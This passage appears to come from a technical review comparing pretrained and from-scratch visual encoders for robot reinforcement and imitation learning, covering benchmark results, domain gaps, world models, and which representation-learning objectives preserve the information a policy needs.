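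A pretrained encoder that helps with imitation may not help with RL. Behaviour cloning trains on images of competent behaviour, each paired with the right action. An RL agent has to discover good actions, and its critic has to estimate values for the states the agent reaches both early in training, when it is clumsy, and later, when it is skilled. The agent also generates its own training images, often millions of them, so an encoder trained from scratch is no longer short of data.

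### The same encoders in RL

Majumdar and colleagues tested frozen encoders on seven groups of tasks, five with imitation and two with RL. The table gives success rates in percent, except for DeepMind Control and the three-fingered robot, where the scores are on a similar scale. The scratch encoder is a vision transformer trained end-to-end. The MVP model tested here is larger than the original and was trained on 4.5 million images.

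| Tasks | Policy learning | Scratch | R3M | MVP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit hand | Imitation | 44.0 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 47.3 |
| Meta-World arm | Imitation | 49.9 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.5 |
| DeepMind Control | Imitation | 43.5 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 55.5 |
| Three-fingered robot | Imitation | 56.1 | 69.2 | 74.1 | 62.0 |
| Finding a named object | Imitation | 28.5 | 22.7 | 55.0 | 56.6 |
| Finding the place in a photo | RL | 62.5 | 30.6 | 68.1 | 52.2 |
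| Driving up to an object and picking it up | RL | 47.6 | 33.2 | 65.4 | 49.8 |

R3M was the best encoder on three imitation benchmarks but fell below the scratch encoder on both RL tasks. The cause may be navigation rather than RL, since both tasks involve moving through a building and R3M also fell below the scratch encoder on the one imitation task that does. Its training on hands and objects may suit navigation badly. MVP beat the scratch encoder everywhere, though a large transformer is hard to train from scratch. VC-1 outperformed the best earlier encoder by only 1.2% on average and was not the best on every task. After further training for each domain, it matched or beat the best known results on all seven benchmarks.

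In *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 14 frozen encoders on the same 21 simulated robot tasks with three learning methods: DrQ-v2, behavioural cloning, and a method that rewards an agent for matching a demonstration in the encoder's features. The ranking of the encoders changed with the method. R3M ranked first with behavioural cloning and second to last with the feature-based reward.

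The RL rankings were also unstable. When Hu and colleagues repeated the Meta-World runs with six new random seeds, R3M's success rate changed by around 25%. CLIP was about 20% ahead of another encoder on Meta-World, yet the estimated chance that it was really better was only 40 to 60%. RL comparisons with few runs can therefore seldom show which pretrained encoder is better. Hu and colleagues compared pretrained encoders only with each other, so their results do not show whether any beats end-to-end RL.

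### A stronger network trained from scratch

Xiao and colleagues made the most direct case for using these encoders in RL. They trained PPO on frozen MVP features in PixMC, a set of eight tasks for simulated robot arms. The resulting agent did nearly as well on five tasks as one that received the true state, and MVP beat an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels on seven.

"Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control" (MVP) has weaker evidence against end-to-end training. It tested RL training of the whole transformer on only one task, picking up a block. This took eight GPUs instead of one, and every run ended with zero success, even when the transformer started from MVP's weights. MVP also beat CURL and RAD, but in reimplementations that replaced those agents' small convolutional networks with a transformer. These results show that PPO struggled to train a large transformer, but not whether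 a smaller encoder would need outside images at all.

Hansen, Yuan and colleagues tested the smaller encoder in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2023, first posted in 2022). They trained a convolutional network of four to six layers from scratch with random image shifts, and compared it with frozen PVR, MVP and R3M encoders. The 17 tasks comprised two from Adroit, five from DeepMind Control, the eight from PixMC and two on a real robot arm. They kept the settings of the earlier experiments, which had been chosen for the pretrained encoders.

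The table gives their results for behavioural cloning. Scores are success rates in percent, except on DeepMind Control, where the maximum is 1,000. The last column takes the best of the three pretrained encoders on each task, so the comparison favours pretraining.

| Task | Scratch, no augmentation | Scratch, random shifts | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit, turn a pen | 22.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
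| Adroit, move a ball | 16.9 | 51.4 | 47.5 |
| finger-spin | 648 | 661 | 699 |
| reacher-easy | 261 | 657 | 615 |
| cheetah-run | 470 | 449 | 558 |
| walker-stand | 699 | 876 | 818 |
| walker-walk | 699 | 792 | 788 |
| Real robot, reach | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Real robot, pick up | 25 | 55 | 35 |

With shift augmentation, the small network did better than the frozen encoders on five tasks and worse on four, though many of the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. On Adroit, adding shifts closed most or all of a very large gap. The advantage that Parisi and colleagues had found therefore came partly from their baseline's lack of augmentation. With only ten demonstrations per task, the frozen encoders still did slightly better.

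The same held in RL. On PixMC, PPO with the small network performed about as well as PPO with the frozen encoders on most tasks, and no pretrained encoder was consistently best. On DeepMind Control, ordinary DrQ-v2 was competitive with versions that used a frozen encoder. Hansen and colleagues reported these results as learning curves, each averaged over five runs.

The DrQ-v2 comparison has a flaw that favours the encoder trained from scratch. Hansen and colleagues removed the random image shifts when they used a frozen encoder, but Stooke and colleagues had found that RL on DeepMind Control needs those shifts even with a frozen encoder. The missing shifts could explain part of the frozen encoders' deficit. The frozen encoders also received images enlarged from 84 to 224 pixels a side.

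Frozen encoders saved computation, but less in RL than in imitation learning. In behavioural cloning, each demonstration can be encoded once and its features stored, which cut the time per update on Adroit from 0.263 to 0.003 seconds. An RL agent keeps producing new images that also have to be encoded. With the fastest frozen encoder, PPO's time per iteration fell from 19.4 to 11.9 seconds, but DrQ-v2's time per 1,000 frames rose from 10.2 to 13.0 seconds.

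### Domain gap and fine-tuning

Hansen and colleagues blamed the frozen encoders' results on a domain gap, the difference between the images an encoder was trained on and those it is used on. Real kitchens, for example, look little like a simulated hand on a plain background. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the encoders on Adroit demonstrations by behavioural cloning. The table gives success rates in percent.

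| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned, no augmentation | Fine-tuned, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9 | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| MVP | 44.0 | 18.7 | 31.1 |
| R3M | 64.0 | 55.5 | 80.5 |
| Small network from scratch | Not applicable | 19.4 | 63.1 |

Fine-tuning with shifts made R3M much better than the scratch network, so its pretraining was useful. Without shifts, fine-tuning hurt all three pretrained encoders. MVP, the only transformer among them, did best when frozen. Hansen and colleagues did not repeat this test with RL.

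A domain gap could explain the gains, but so could the change in training loss. Fine-tuning shows the encoder new images and also trains it to predict an expert's actions, which might help even an encoder pretrained on perfectly matched images. Parisi and colleagues had changed only the images, by training MoCo on frames from the simulators instead of ImageNet. This gave no clear gain in Habitat and worse results in the other simulators. However, their frames came from the few demonstrations used for imitation, so the encoder had far less variety to learn from. A fair test would keep the loss and the number of images fixed and change only the source of the images.

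Xiao and colleagues came closer to such a test by using the same masked loss on different images. Pretraining on frames of people handling objects gave better RL results than pretraining on ImageNet in seven of eight tasks. The content of the images evidently matters, even when all of them are real and the task is simulated.

Later work confirms that fine-tuning can make a large difference, including for transformers. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a robot policy with a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder reached 97.0% average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks with demonstrations. Freezing DINOv2 cut this to 77.2%, slightly below the 78.1% of a transformer trained from random weights. In a test of how well the features predicted the right actions, freezing lowered the explained variance from 81% to 24%. These results show that even a strong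 general encoder can leave much of the relevant detail hard to use, though the policy was not trained with RL, where the critic's noisy gradient would fine-tune the encoder.

### Frozen encoders in world models

The experiments described so far used agents without a world model. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) put frozen encoders into DreamerV3 and, on DeepMind Control only, TD-MPC2. The encoders included R3M, VC-1, CLIP and DINOv2, and each had one trainable linear layer on top. The ten tasks came from DeepMind Control, ManiSkill2 (a robot-arm simulator) and Miniworld (a simple three-dimensional maze). Agents trained for 3 or 5 million steps.

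The original agents, which learned their encoders from scratch, usually needed no more data than the agents with pretrained encoders. They also did better in tests of out-of-distribution generalization, which used scenes with colours, sizes or objects held back from training. VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder that did well in both the DeepMind Control and the robot-arm versions of these tests.

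DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 train their encoders from scratch, but they use reward-free losses on in-domain data as well as reward. The result therefore counts against frozen outside encoders, but it doesn't support training an encoder on reward alone.

Schneider and colleagues looked for the cause in the world models. They measured how well each model predicted future features and rewards on 200 recorded trajectories from one task, pendulum swing-up. The models with pretrained encoders predicted the next features about as well as those trained from scratch, and feature prediction error correlated only weakly with the agents' scores (−0.22). Reward prediction error correlated more strongly (−0.66). States with similar rewards also lay closer together in the feature space of the models trained from scratch. They concluded that frozen features make reward hard to predict, so an agent that practises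 on predicted rewards learns from wrong ones.

This explanation is plausible, but a correlation cannot prove it. An agent that performs badly seldom reaches highly rewarded states, so its model has fewer examples of them to learn from. Poor reward prediction could therefore be a result of poor performance as well as a cause. In addition, one encoder trained to segment images predicted reward accurately, but the agent that used it did not perform well.

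The domain gap cannot fully explain the result either. Schneider and colleagues also pretrained autoencoders on images from the tasks themselves and froze them, and these still did worse than encoders trained from scratch. Freezing itself seems to hurt performance in these agents.

### Visual changes absent from training

Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also used DreamerV3 but judged pretrained encoders more favourably. They tested DINOv2 and CLIP frozen, with the last quarter of the layers fine-tuned, and with all layers fine-tuned. A simulated arm had to pick up household objects from a table, and a simulated car had to drive along a busy motorway. The encoder trained from scratch was DreamerV3's convolutional network without augmentation.

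With new objects in new positions on the same table, the encoder trained from scratch again did better than the pretrained ones, as Schneider and colleagues had found. When Jones and colleagues then changed the table's wood from light to dark, the scratch agent's return fell by 106% on a scale where zero is random play, so it did worse than random. It tended to turn its camera away from the table, as did the agents with fully fine-tuned encoders. The return of the agent with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 fell by only 28%.

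The driving agents trained mostly in bright, clear weather and then faced fog, rain and darkness. The agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its return under the milder conditions and 87% under the harsher ones. The agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%, respectively.

| | Schneider and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | Frozen | Frozen, partly fine-tuned, fully fine-tuned |
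| Runs per setting | 6 | 3 |
| Variation in training | Colours and sizes, or objects and positions | Objects and positions, or starting lane and slight weather changes |
| Changes in the test | New values of what varied in training | The same, then a new table surface; for driving, fog, rain and darkness |
| Augmentation for scratch encoder | None in DreamerV3, random shifts in TD-MPC2 | None |
| Better under visual change | Scratch | Scratch for new objects and positions; frozen or partly fine-tuned for new surfaces and weather |

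Differences in experimental design explain most of the disagreement. Schneider and colleagues trained their DeepMind Control agents on 80% of the available colours and tested them on the other 20%. An encoder trained from scratch on so many colours can learn to ignore colour, so a new shade causes little difficulty. Jones and colleagues never varied the table's surface during training, so their scratch encoder could not learn from training to ignore it. DINOv2 and CLIP had already been trained on images with a vast range of surfaces and lighting. The best evidence for this explanation is that the ranking of the same trained agents reversed when only the table's surface changed. Fine-tuning cannot be the main reason, because the frozen encoders were also robust to the change.

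Full fine-tuning appears to erase the pretrained features that protect the agent. Jones and colleagues used each encoder's features to classify ImageNet photographs, and accuracy fell sharply after full fine-tuning. Across their encoders, this accuracy correlated with driving returns under the hardest conditions (0.92) and with returns on the new table (0.86), though they compared only a handful of encoders.

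Strong augmentation might have protected the scratch agent too. Hansen and colleagues ran a similar test, in which policies trained by behaviour cloning were tested on DeepMind Control scenes with random colours or moving video backgrounds. The best frozen encoder scored 37.2 out of 100 with random colours and 9.2 with video backgrounds. A small network trained from scratch with random colour changes scored 53.1 and 33.0, respectively. When it was trained on images blended with outside pictures instead, it scored 39.3 and 46.6. Outside images can therefore make an agent more robust without pretraining its encoder. Jones and colleagues did not compare pretraining with this alternative.

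Neither study found that pretraining made world-model agents learn faster. Jones and colleagues measured the steps each run needed to reach 90% of its own highest return. For the tabletop task, the median was 729,000 steps from scratch and 559,000 with a frozen DINOv2. For driving, the medians were 193,000 and 218,000. None of the differences between learning curves was statistically significant, but with only three runs per encoder, the test was very unlikely to detect one. The measure also doesn't show how high a return each run reached. In driving, the fine-tuned DINOv2 agents finished with higher returns than the scratch agent even in the conditions they had trained in. Since fine-tuning did not speed up learning, the fixed features that Schneider and colleagues blamed are probably not the only obstacle.

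### RL results with newer encoders

*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) includes the augmented baseline that Jones and colleagues lacked. Its agents trained in one house and were then tested at three levels of visual change. The pretrained encoders were frozen. The table gives success rates.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
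| PPO from scratch, no augmentation | 0.52 | 0.29 | Not given |
| PPO from scratch, augmentation | 0.52 | 0.35 | Not given |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Augmentation made no reliable difference after 300,000 steps, while frozen DINOv2 features clearly helped. This is stronger evidence for pretraining than a comparison with an unaugmented agent would be, although a different augmentation might have worked better. TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 also beat TD-MPC2 with its own learned encoder, but that comparison is less well controlled because the two agents used different image resolutions and numbers of past frames.

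Other frozen encoders did not share DINOv2's advantage. At the first level, PPO reached at most 0.47 with I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of an image, and 0.35 with a masked autoencoder, the type of model used in MVP and VC-1. Both scores were below that of PPO trained from scratch. Pretraining on a large outside dataset is evidently not enough to make an encoder robust.

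DINOv2's robustness to changes in a scene's appearance has limits. In *Cleanly-DINO* (2026), SAC learned equally well from raw DINOv2 features and from a version fitted to the task, but when the scene's appearance changed, the agent with raw features lost about twice as much performance as the other. Since both agents used DINOv2, the experiment doesn't measure how much performance an agent with an encoder trained from scratch would have lost.

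Atari is a harder case for encoders pretrained on outside images. In *Combining Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) trained PPO for 10 million steps on features from a frozen Swin, a large general vision model. PPO with Swin did worse than the usual end-to-end network in Ms. Pacman and Breakout, even though that network used PPO's default settings, without augmentation. Piccoli and colleagues suspect that game screens differ too much from Swin's training images. A combination of several smaller encoders pretrained on each game's frames did better than Swin in both games.

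Some robotics researchers now adapt a general encoder before RL begins. In *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for handling wires and cables, the policy starts from DINOv2 and first learns by imitating a policy that has access to the true state. PPO then trains only the policy's last layer and the critic, while DINOv2 stays frozen. The critic receives the true state instead of images, so its value estimates don't depend on the visual features. Hung and colleagues instead use RL to fine-tune DINOv2 with the rest of the agent.

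## What reward-free features can leave out

A pretrained encoder can fail because its training images look nothing like the task. Even if the images match perfectly, it can fail when its loss can be minimized without encoding some fact that the policy needs. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) worked out which losses allow this.

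A representation is sufficient if an agent can compute an optimal policy from it. With φ for the encoder and *s* for the true state, the condition is

$$\phi(s_1)=\phi(s_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi^*(a\mid s_1)=\pi^*(a\mid s_2)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Under the weaker of two conditions, the encoder may merge two states only if the same behaviour is optimal in both. The stricter condition also requires equal optimal values, *Q*\*(*s*₁, *a*) = *Q*\*(*s*₂, *a*), for every action. Suppose two rooms each hold a chest, one full and one empty, and the best action in either room is to open it. Features that merge the rooms still support the right action in both. But the critic gives both rooms the same average value, so nothing in its estimates favours the corridor that leads to the full chest. The stricter condition guarantees that Q-learning, the method behind the deep Q-network, converges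 to an optimal policy, while the weaker one does not. Neither limits how long learning takes.

Sufficiency is a weak requirement, since the raw image usually meets it. Echchahed and Castro point out that features with too little information keep an agent from the optimal policy, while features with too much slow its learning. A reward-free loss can produce features with either problem.

### Three objectives and their guarantees

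Rakelly and colleagues compared three objectives based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y).$$

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. Contrastive losses such as InfoNCE are a practical way to maximise mutual information from samples. In the table, *Z* stands for the features and *A* for the action.

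| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Related losses | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward information | $I(Z_{t+1};Z_t,A_t)$ | Latent prediction with actions, as in SPR | Yes, if reward depends only on the state |
| State-only information | $I(Z_{t+k};Z_t)$ | Contrast over time, as in CPC and ATC | Not in general |
| Inverse information | $I(A_t;Z_{t+k}\mid Z_t)$ | Identifying the action between two images | Not in general |

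The analysis assumes data from every state and perfect optimisation. An objective that fails under these ideal conditions is not guaranteed to work under worse ones.

The proof for forward information starts with features that, together with the action, predict the next state as well as the true state and the action do. These features also predict everything that follows from the next state, including all later rewards. An action's value is the average of those rewards, so the features determine it too. The drawback is that the features must capture everything predictable, even what doesn't matter for the task.

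For the other two objectives, Rakelly and colleagues built small environments in which a representation can maximise the objective but limit a policy to half the optimal return. In the environment for state-only information, two states require different actions to reach the reward, but under a random policy both lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. A representation that merges the two states still maximises the objective, but it lowers the best achievable return from 1.0 to 0.5.

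In the example environment for inverse information, an encoder can give two states the same representation and still preserve enough information to identify every action from the representations before and after it. Adding reward prediction to the objective does not force the encoder to distinguish the two states if they have the same immediate reward.

### A lamp that shows which action pays

A simpler example shows how contrast over time can miss information the agent needs. A screen shows a lamp whose colour, red or green, is picked at random at every step. The agent has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 1 when the lamp is red, and the right one gives a reward of 1 when it is green. The reward does not appear on the screen.

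An agent that can see the lamp receives a reward of 1 per step, while an agent that can't see it receives an average reward of 0.5. When γ is 0.99, the optimal values are 100 for the right choice and 99 for the wrong one. The features therefore have to include the lamp's colour, even though it changes the value of an action by only 1%.

Suppose the training data come from random button presses, and a batch holds 512 frames that differ only in the lamp's colour. If the contrastive loss matches two crops of the same frame, as CURL's does, the colour rules out about half of the wrong answers, so representing it lowers the loss from 6.24 to about 5.55. If the loss instead matches each frame with the next one, it stays at 6.24 whether or not the encoder represents the colour, because the next colour is independent of the current one. Adding other objects to the scene would make the matching easier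 but would not make the colour useful.

The encoder may still keep the colour by accident, since the loss does not penalise this. But the loss also allows the encoder to discard the colour, and a policy on top of a frozen encoder could not recover it.

Features trained by reconstruction keep the lamp's colour if they have enough capacity, because the decoder needs it to redraw the image. A very small lamp could still disappear from the features, like the ball in Pong. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that a variational autoencoder's features are sufficient when it reconstructs its input perfectly, but not necessarily otherwise.

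Forward prediction with actions also fails in this example. It is guaranteed to work only when the reward depends on the state alone, and here the reward depends on the lamp and the button together. Rakelly and colleagues note this exception in a footnote. If the next frame shows whether the agent has just won, forward prediction has to keep the lamp's colour, because the colour and the button together determine what the frame shows. Contrast over time still doesn't have to keep it, because a random button press has a one-half chance of winning whichever colour the lamp is.

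| Loss | Reward not on screen | Win shown in next frame |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Keeps the lamp, given enough capacity | The same |
| Contrast over time, single frames | May drop it | May drop it |
| Forward prediction with actions | May drop it | Keeps it |
| Action identification | May drop it | Keeps it, unless the frames also show the button press |
| TD loss | Favours keeping it | Favours keeping it |

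The TD loss favours features that keep the lamp's colour, because a critic without the colour can only predict the average reward and is wrong by 0.5 at every step. Here, reward is a better training signal than prediction over time.

Whether the features include the lamp's colour also depends on the data. If a skilled player made the recordings and the next frame shows a hand on the chosen button, the colour predicts where the hand will be. Encoding the colour then helps a model trained by contrast over time to match each frame with the next.

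Overlapping frame stacks can hide the problem. In the DeepMind Control experiments of Stooke and colleagues, each input holds three frames, and ATC matches it with the input one step later. The two inputs share two frames, including the current one, so the lamp's current colour appears in both and helps to match them. On Atari, they used four-frame stacks and a three-step delay, so the inputs still share the current frame. Only the DeepMind Lab inputs, which are single frames, do not overlap. Good results for ATC on DeepMind Control and Atari therefore do not show that contrast over time would preserve the lamp's colour without the overlap.

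### Missing fruit and grippers

Rakelly and colleagues tested their predictions in a simple video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and used the features to train agents with SAC, with five runs per experiment.

The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, so an encoder can identify the agent's actions without representing the fruit. As predicted, the agent using this encoder learned more slowly and reached a lower score. A decoder trained on the encoder's features located the fruit poorly. Training the encoder on play by an optimal policy did not solve the problem.

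In another version of the game, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. One action sets the gripper, so under random play its current position does not predict its next one. State-only contrast lost almost all information about the gripper, and a decoder did no better than chance at telling whether it was open. The agent learned to move under the fruit but opened and closed the gripper at random. Forward prediction with actions worked in both versions and did at least as well as end-to-end RL.

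A further test suggests that TD learning did not cause the failures. Rakelly and colleagues trained the critic directly on nearly optimal values, and the insufficient features still led to poor policies. Yet the average value error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient features. The researchers suggest that small errors in a few states can change behaviour greatly, as in the lamp example, where the two buttons differ in value by only 1%.

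An insufficient objective doesn't always produce a bad encoder. For action identification, Rakelly and colleagues penalized the amount of information in the features, tuning the penalty so that it did not harm action prediction. Without that penalty, the encoder might have kept the fruit anyway. This helps explain why identifying actions could be the most useful single loss in the SGI experiments on Atari, even though it isn't guaranteed to produce sufficient features. The encoders in those experiments also kept learning during RL.

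### Features spent on irrelevant motion

The opposite failure occurs when the features are filled with predictable motion that has nothing to do with the task. In Yarats and colleagues' test with bouncing balls, PlaNet and SLAC suffered badly from this, while SAC+AE did not. *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) later studied the problem for encoders trained on video without recorded actions.

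Noise can be independent, meaning that the environment redraws it at every step, like static on a screen. It can also be exogenous, meaning that it changes over time in its own way regardless of the agent's actions, like geese walking past in the background.

Without exogenous noise, Misra and colleagues proved that two methods can recover the true state from enough video. One predicts a later frame. The other is a form of temporal contrast that learns to tell real pairs of frames from false ones. RL on the frozen features then needs a number of episodes that does not depend on how complex the encoder is. The proof assumes that the video covers every state the agent can reach, and that the people or agents in it did not base their actions on noise. It also assumes that different states have different futures. For prediction a fixed number of steps ahead, the margin between them is

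$$\beta=\min_{s_1\neq s_2}\ \tfrac12\sum_{x'}\big|P(x'\mid s_1)-P(x'\mid s_2)\big|,$$

where *x*′ is the later frame. The amount of video needed grows with 1/β², so halving the margin quadruples it. In the lamp example with random play, red and green have identical futures, so β is zero and the guarantee does not apply.

Misra and colleagues proved that when there is exogenous noise, no method can guarantee a compact, useful encoder from video alone. In their example, a screen is full of identical mazes and the agent controls just one. Video without recorded actions does not show which one, so the encoder has to represent them all.

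The proof replaces the mazes with *d* on–off switches, only one of which the agent controls. In the video, all the switches flip with the same probability. There are 2ᵈ possible combinations, but the agent needs to know the position of only one switch. With 25 switches, an encoder limited to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) distinct outputs can leave the agent more than 0.01 short of the maximum reward of 1. More video or more RL cannot close this gap.

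The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it may appear. The guaranteed loss is small, and a list of 50 real-valued features can take far more than 16.8 million values. The theorem also covers only frozen encoders, so an encoder that keeps learning from reward could avoid the limit. It mainly shows that recorded actions provide information that no amount of video can replace.

### Temporal contrast and moving diamonds

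Misra and colleagues also explain why temporal contrast is more vulnerable to exogenous noise than predicting pixels. In their example, the hidden state and the noise are one bit each, both bits flip at every step in the data, and an encoder can keep only one of them. Both bits distinguish real pairs of frames from false ones equally well, so the contrastive loss is the same whether the encoder keeps the state or the noise.

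The bit that frame prediction favours also depends on how many pixels each bit affects. Suppose that *l* of *m* noisy pixels reflect the irrelevant bit and the rest reflect the state. The excess loss is ln 2 + 0.193*l* if the encoder keeps the state, and ln 2 + 0.193(*m* − *l*) if it keeps the irrelevant bit. If 2 of 10 pixels reflect the irrelevant bit, the losses are 1.08 and 2.24, so training favours the state. If 8 of 10 do, training favours the irrelevant bit. The tendency of pixel losses to favour large objects therefore helps when the agent takes up more of the image than the distraction does.

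To test the theory, Misra and colleagues drew ten small moving diamonds over the images of three environments: a grid world in which the agent must reach a key, and two first-person shooting tasks in ViZDoom. They pretrained encoders, froze them, and used PPO to train policies on their outputs, with three runs per setting.

Frame prediction and temporal contrast both worked without the diamonds, but temporal contrast failed completely when they were present. Frame prediction still supported learning with the diamonds, but it scored much lower in the grid world, and its score there fell further as the diamonds grew larger or more numerous. It lost little when the diamonds jumped to random positions at every step, which made them independent noise. Even on clean images, the autoencoder was inconsistent, doing well in ViZDoom but not in the grid world.

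ACRO was the best encoder in all the tasks. It learns to identify an action from two frames up to several steps apart, so it needs recorded actions and ignores the diamonds, which do not help to identify the action.

This seems to conflict with the fruit experiment, where an encoder trained to identify actions did badly. The likely explanation is that the important objects in these tasks, such as keys and monsters, shift across the agent's view when the agent moves. Their positions therefore help identify the action, whereas a falling fruit's position does not. Training an encoder to identify actions removes whatever is unrelated to the agent's movements, whether that is a distracting diamond or the fruit the agent has to catch. A loss that has no information about the task cannot reliably separate distractions from objects that matter.

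### Action labels for a small part of the data

Some methods try to infer the missing actions from video. They learn a code, called a latent action, that describes the change between two frames. Misra and colleagues expected such codes to capture exogenous noise when noise explains more of the change than the agent does.

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested latent action learning on four DeepMind Control tasks with video backgrounds, changing body colours and a shaking camera. The existing method, LAPO, did worse than imitating the few recordings that had action labels. Several changes, including predicting features instead of pixels, roughly doubled LAPO's performance but left it only slightly above that baseline.

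Enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 was one of the most useful changes. This fits the maze argument that a method does best to record every change if it cannot tell which ones the agent caused. Adding true action labels for 2.5% of the data helped far more, multiplying performance by about 4.2 on average. The resulting policy recovered almost half the performance of imitation with every action labelled. The experiments used imitation rather than RL and had only three runs per setting, but they suggest that a few action labels can help more than a better loss.

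### Pretraining an encoder to rank actions

Reward-free losses may miss what the critic needs, so another option is to pretrain the encoder through a critic. Hung and colleagues did this in Value Representation Pretraining (VRP), the reward-based method that did best in their robot experiments. Comparing VRP with the reward-free encoders helps test what those encoders lacked.

VRP begins with SAC's losses, applied to a fixed set of successful demonstrations. It then adds an action-contrastive loss to the critic's TD loss:

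$$L_Q=L_{\text{TD}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p^+}\,Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Half of the good actions, *p*⁺, come from the demonstrations and half from a policy trained to imitate them. The sum runs over all actions, and the program estimates it by sampling random actions and actions from the current policy. The added loss has the same form as CURL's, with actions in place of images. It falls as the values of the good actions rise above those of other actions.

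After 300,000 updates, Hung and colleagues kept the encoder and the critic's first layer, which combines the image features with the action and the arm's joint readings. They gave the rest of the agent new random weights before starting RL. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) tested keeping the whole critic on six tasks and found little or no benefit, and harm on several. Hung and colleagues argue that the critic's values become outdated as the policy improves, while its features remain useful.

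With EXPO as the RL algorithm, VRP raised the average success rate over all 18 tasks to 91.7%, from 81.0% with random initial weights. The rate rose from 90.6% to 97.8% on the three Robomimic tasks and from 79.1% to 90.5% on the 15 RLBench tasks. The gains were largest in tasks that depend on small details, such as inserting a USB stick. VRP also needed 2.08 times fewer environment steps on average to reach the same success rates, though this figure excludes success rates that VRP never reached. Encoders pretrained by time contrast, imitation or DINOv2 did no better on average than random weights.

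The results with PPO were more favourable to the other encoders. The table gives success rates in percent on Robomimic, with standard errors over three runs for the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg.

| Encoder before RL | Uses reward in pretraining | Square nut | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Not applicable | 64.2 ± 16.5 | 86.4 |
| Time contrast | No | 75.4 ± 5.3 | 89.6 |
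| DINOv2 | No | 81.3 ± 2.8 | 90.6 |
| Imitation | No | 86.7 ± 5.2 | 94.0 |
| Offline EXPO | Yes | 90.4 ± 1.5 | 95.7 |
| VRP | Yes | 93.8 ± 2.9 | 96.8 |

Every form of pretraining helped PPO on average. Hung and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO's policy loss also trains the encoder, so features that predict good actions are directly useful. In EXPO, only the critic's loss trains the encoder.

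Most of the difference between encoders comes from the square nut task, since all of them scored above 90% on the other two. Imitation came within three points of VRP on average without using reward in its loss, although it trained only on successful demonstrations.

### The proprioception shortcut

Pretraining with reward can also produce an encoder that ignores the object. Hung and colleagues tested offline EXPO, which trains a critic on the demonstrations without the action-contrastive loss. When they used EXPO for the RL phase, it scored 89.7% on Robomimic, slightly below the 90.6% for random weights. They attribute this to what they call the proprioception shortcut, where proprioception means the robot's readings of its own position, such as its joint angles.

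In a successful demonstration, the arm's position gives a good idea of how much of the task remains. If success earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, a state 100 steps before success is worth 0.37 and a state 50 steps before it is worth 0.61. A critic can estimate these values from the arm's position alone. Its TD error then becomes small, so the image encoder gets little training signal.

Hung and colleagues measured the shortcut by swapping only the image features or only the robot's readings between pairs of recorded states. A score of 1 means the swap moves the critic's estimate all the way to the other state's value, and 0 means it has no effect.

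| Critic | Swapping the robot's readings | Swapping the image features |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| SAC with imitation | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Offline EXPO | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| VRP | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The action-contrastive loss makes the shortcut less useful. The same arm position can call for different movements depending on where the object is, so ranking the actions requires information from the image.

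Linear probes for the nut's angle support this explanation. VRP's features explained 81% of the variance, time contrast's and DINOv2's each explained 60%, and imitation's explained only 50%, little better than an untrained encoder's. Yet maps of the imitation encoder's responses showed that it did focus on the nut, so an encoder can evidently respond to an object without making its angle easy to read from the features.

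However, the probes do not fully predict RL performance. Imitation scored lower than DINOv2 and time contrast on the probe but led to higher success rates with PPO. A policy needs more than the angle, and other useful information may not be linearly readable.

### How fair the comparison was

In the EXPO experiments, VRP transferred the critic's first layer as well as the encoder. The reward-free methods had no such layer to transfer, so part of VRP's advantage over them may come from starting RL with a partly trained critic. When Hung and colleagues transferred only VRP's encoder, the success rate on Robomimic fell from 98% to 91%, the same as training from scratch.

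PPO provides a fairer test because its critic does not take actions as input, so every method transferred only its encoder. VRP was still ahead, but it led offline EXPO by only 1.1 points, and the comparison covered just three tasks with three runs each. All the PPO agents, including the baseline with random initial weights, began with 50,000 steps of imitation learning that trained the encoder, so the baseline was not purely end-to-end RL.

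The reward-free methods may also have been at a disadvantage. Time contrast compared each frame with only a few negative examples, three of them from other demonstrations, whereas ATC uses hundreds. DINOv2 received images of 84 by 84 pixels, which gave it only a 6 by 6 grid of patches per camera.

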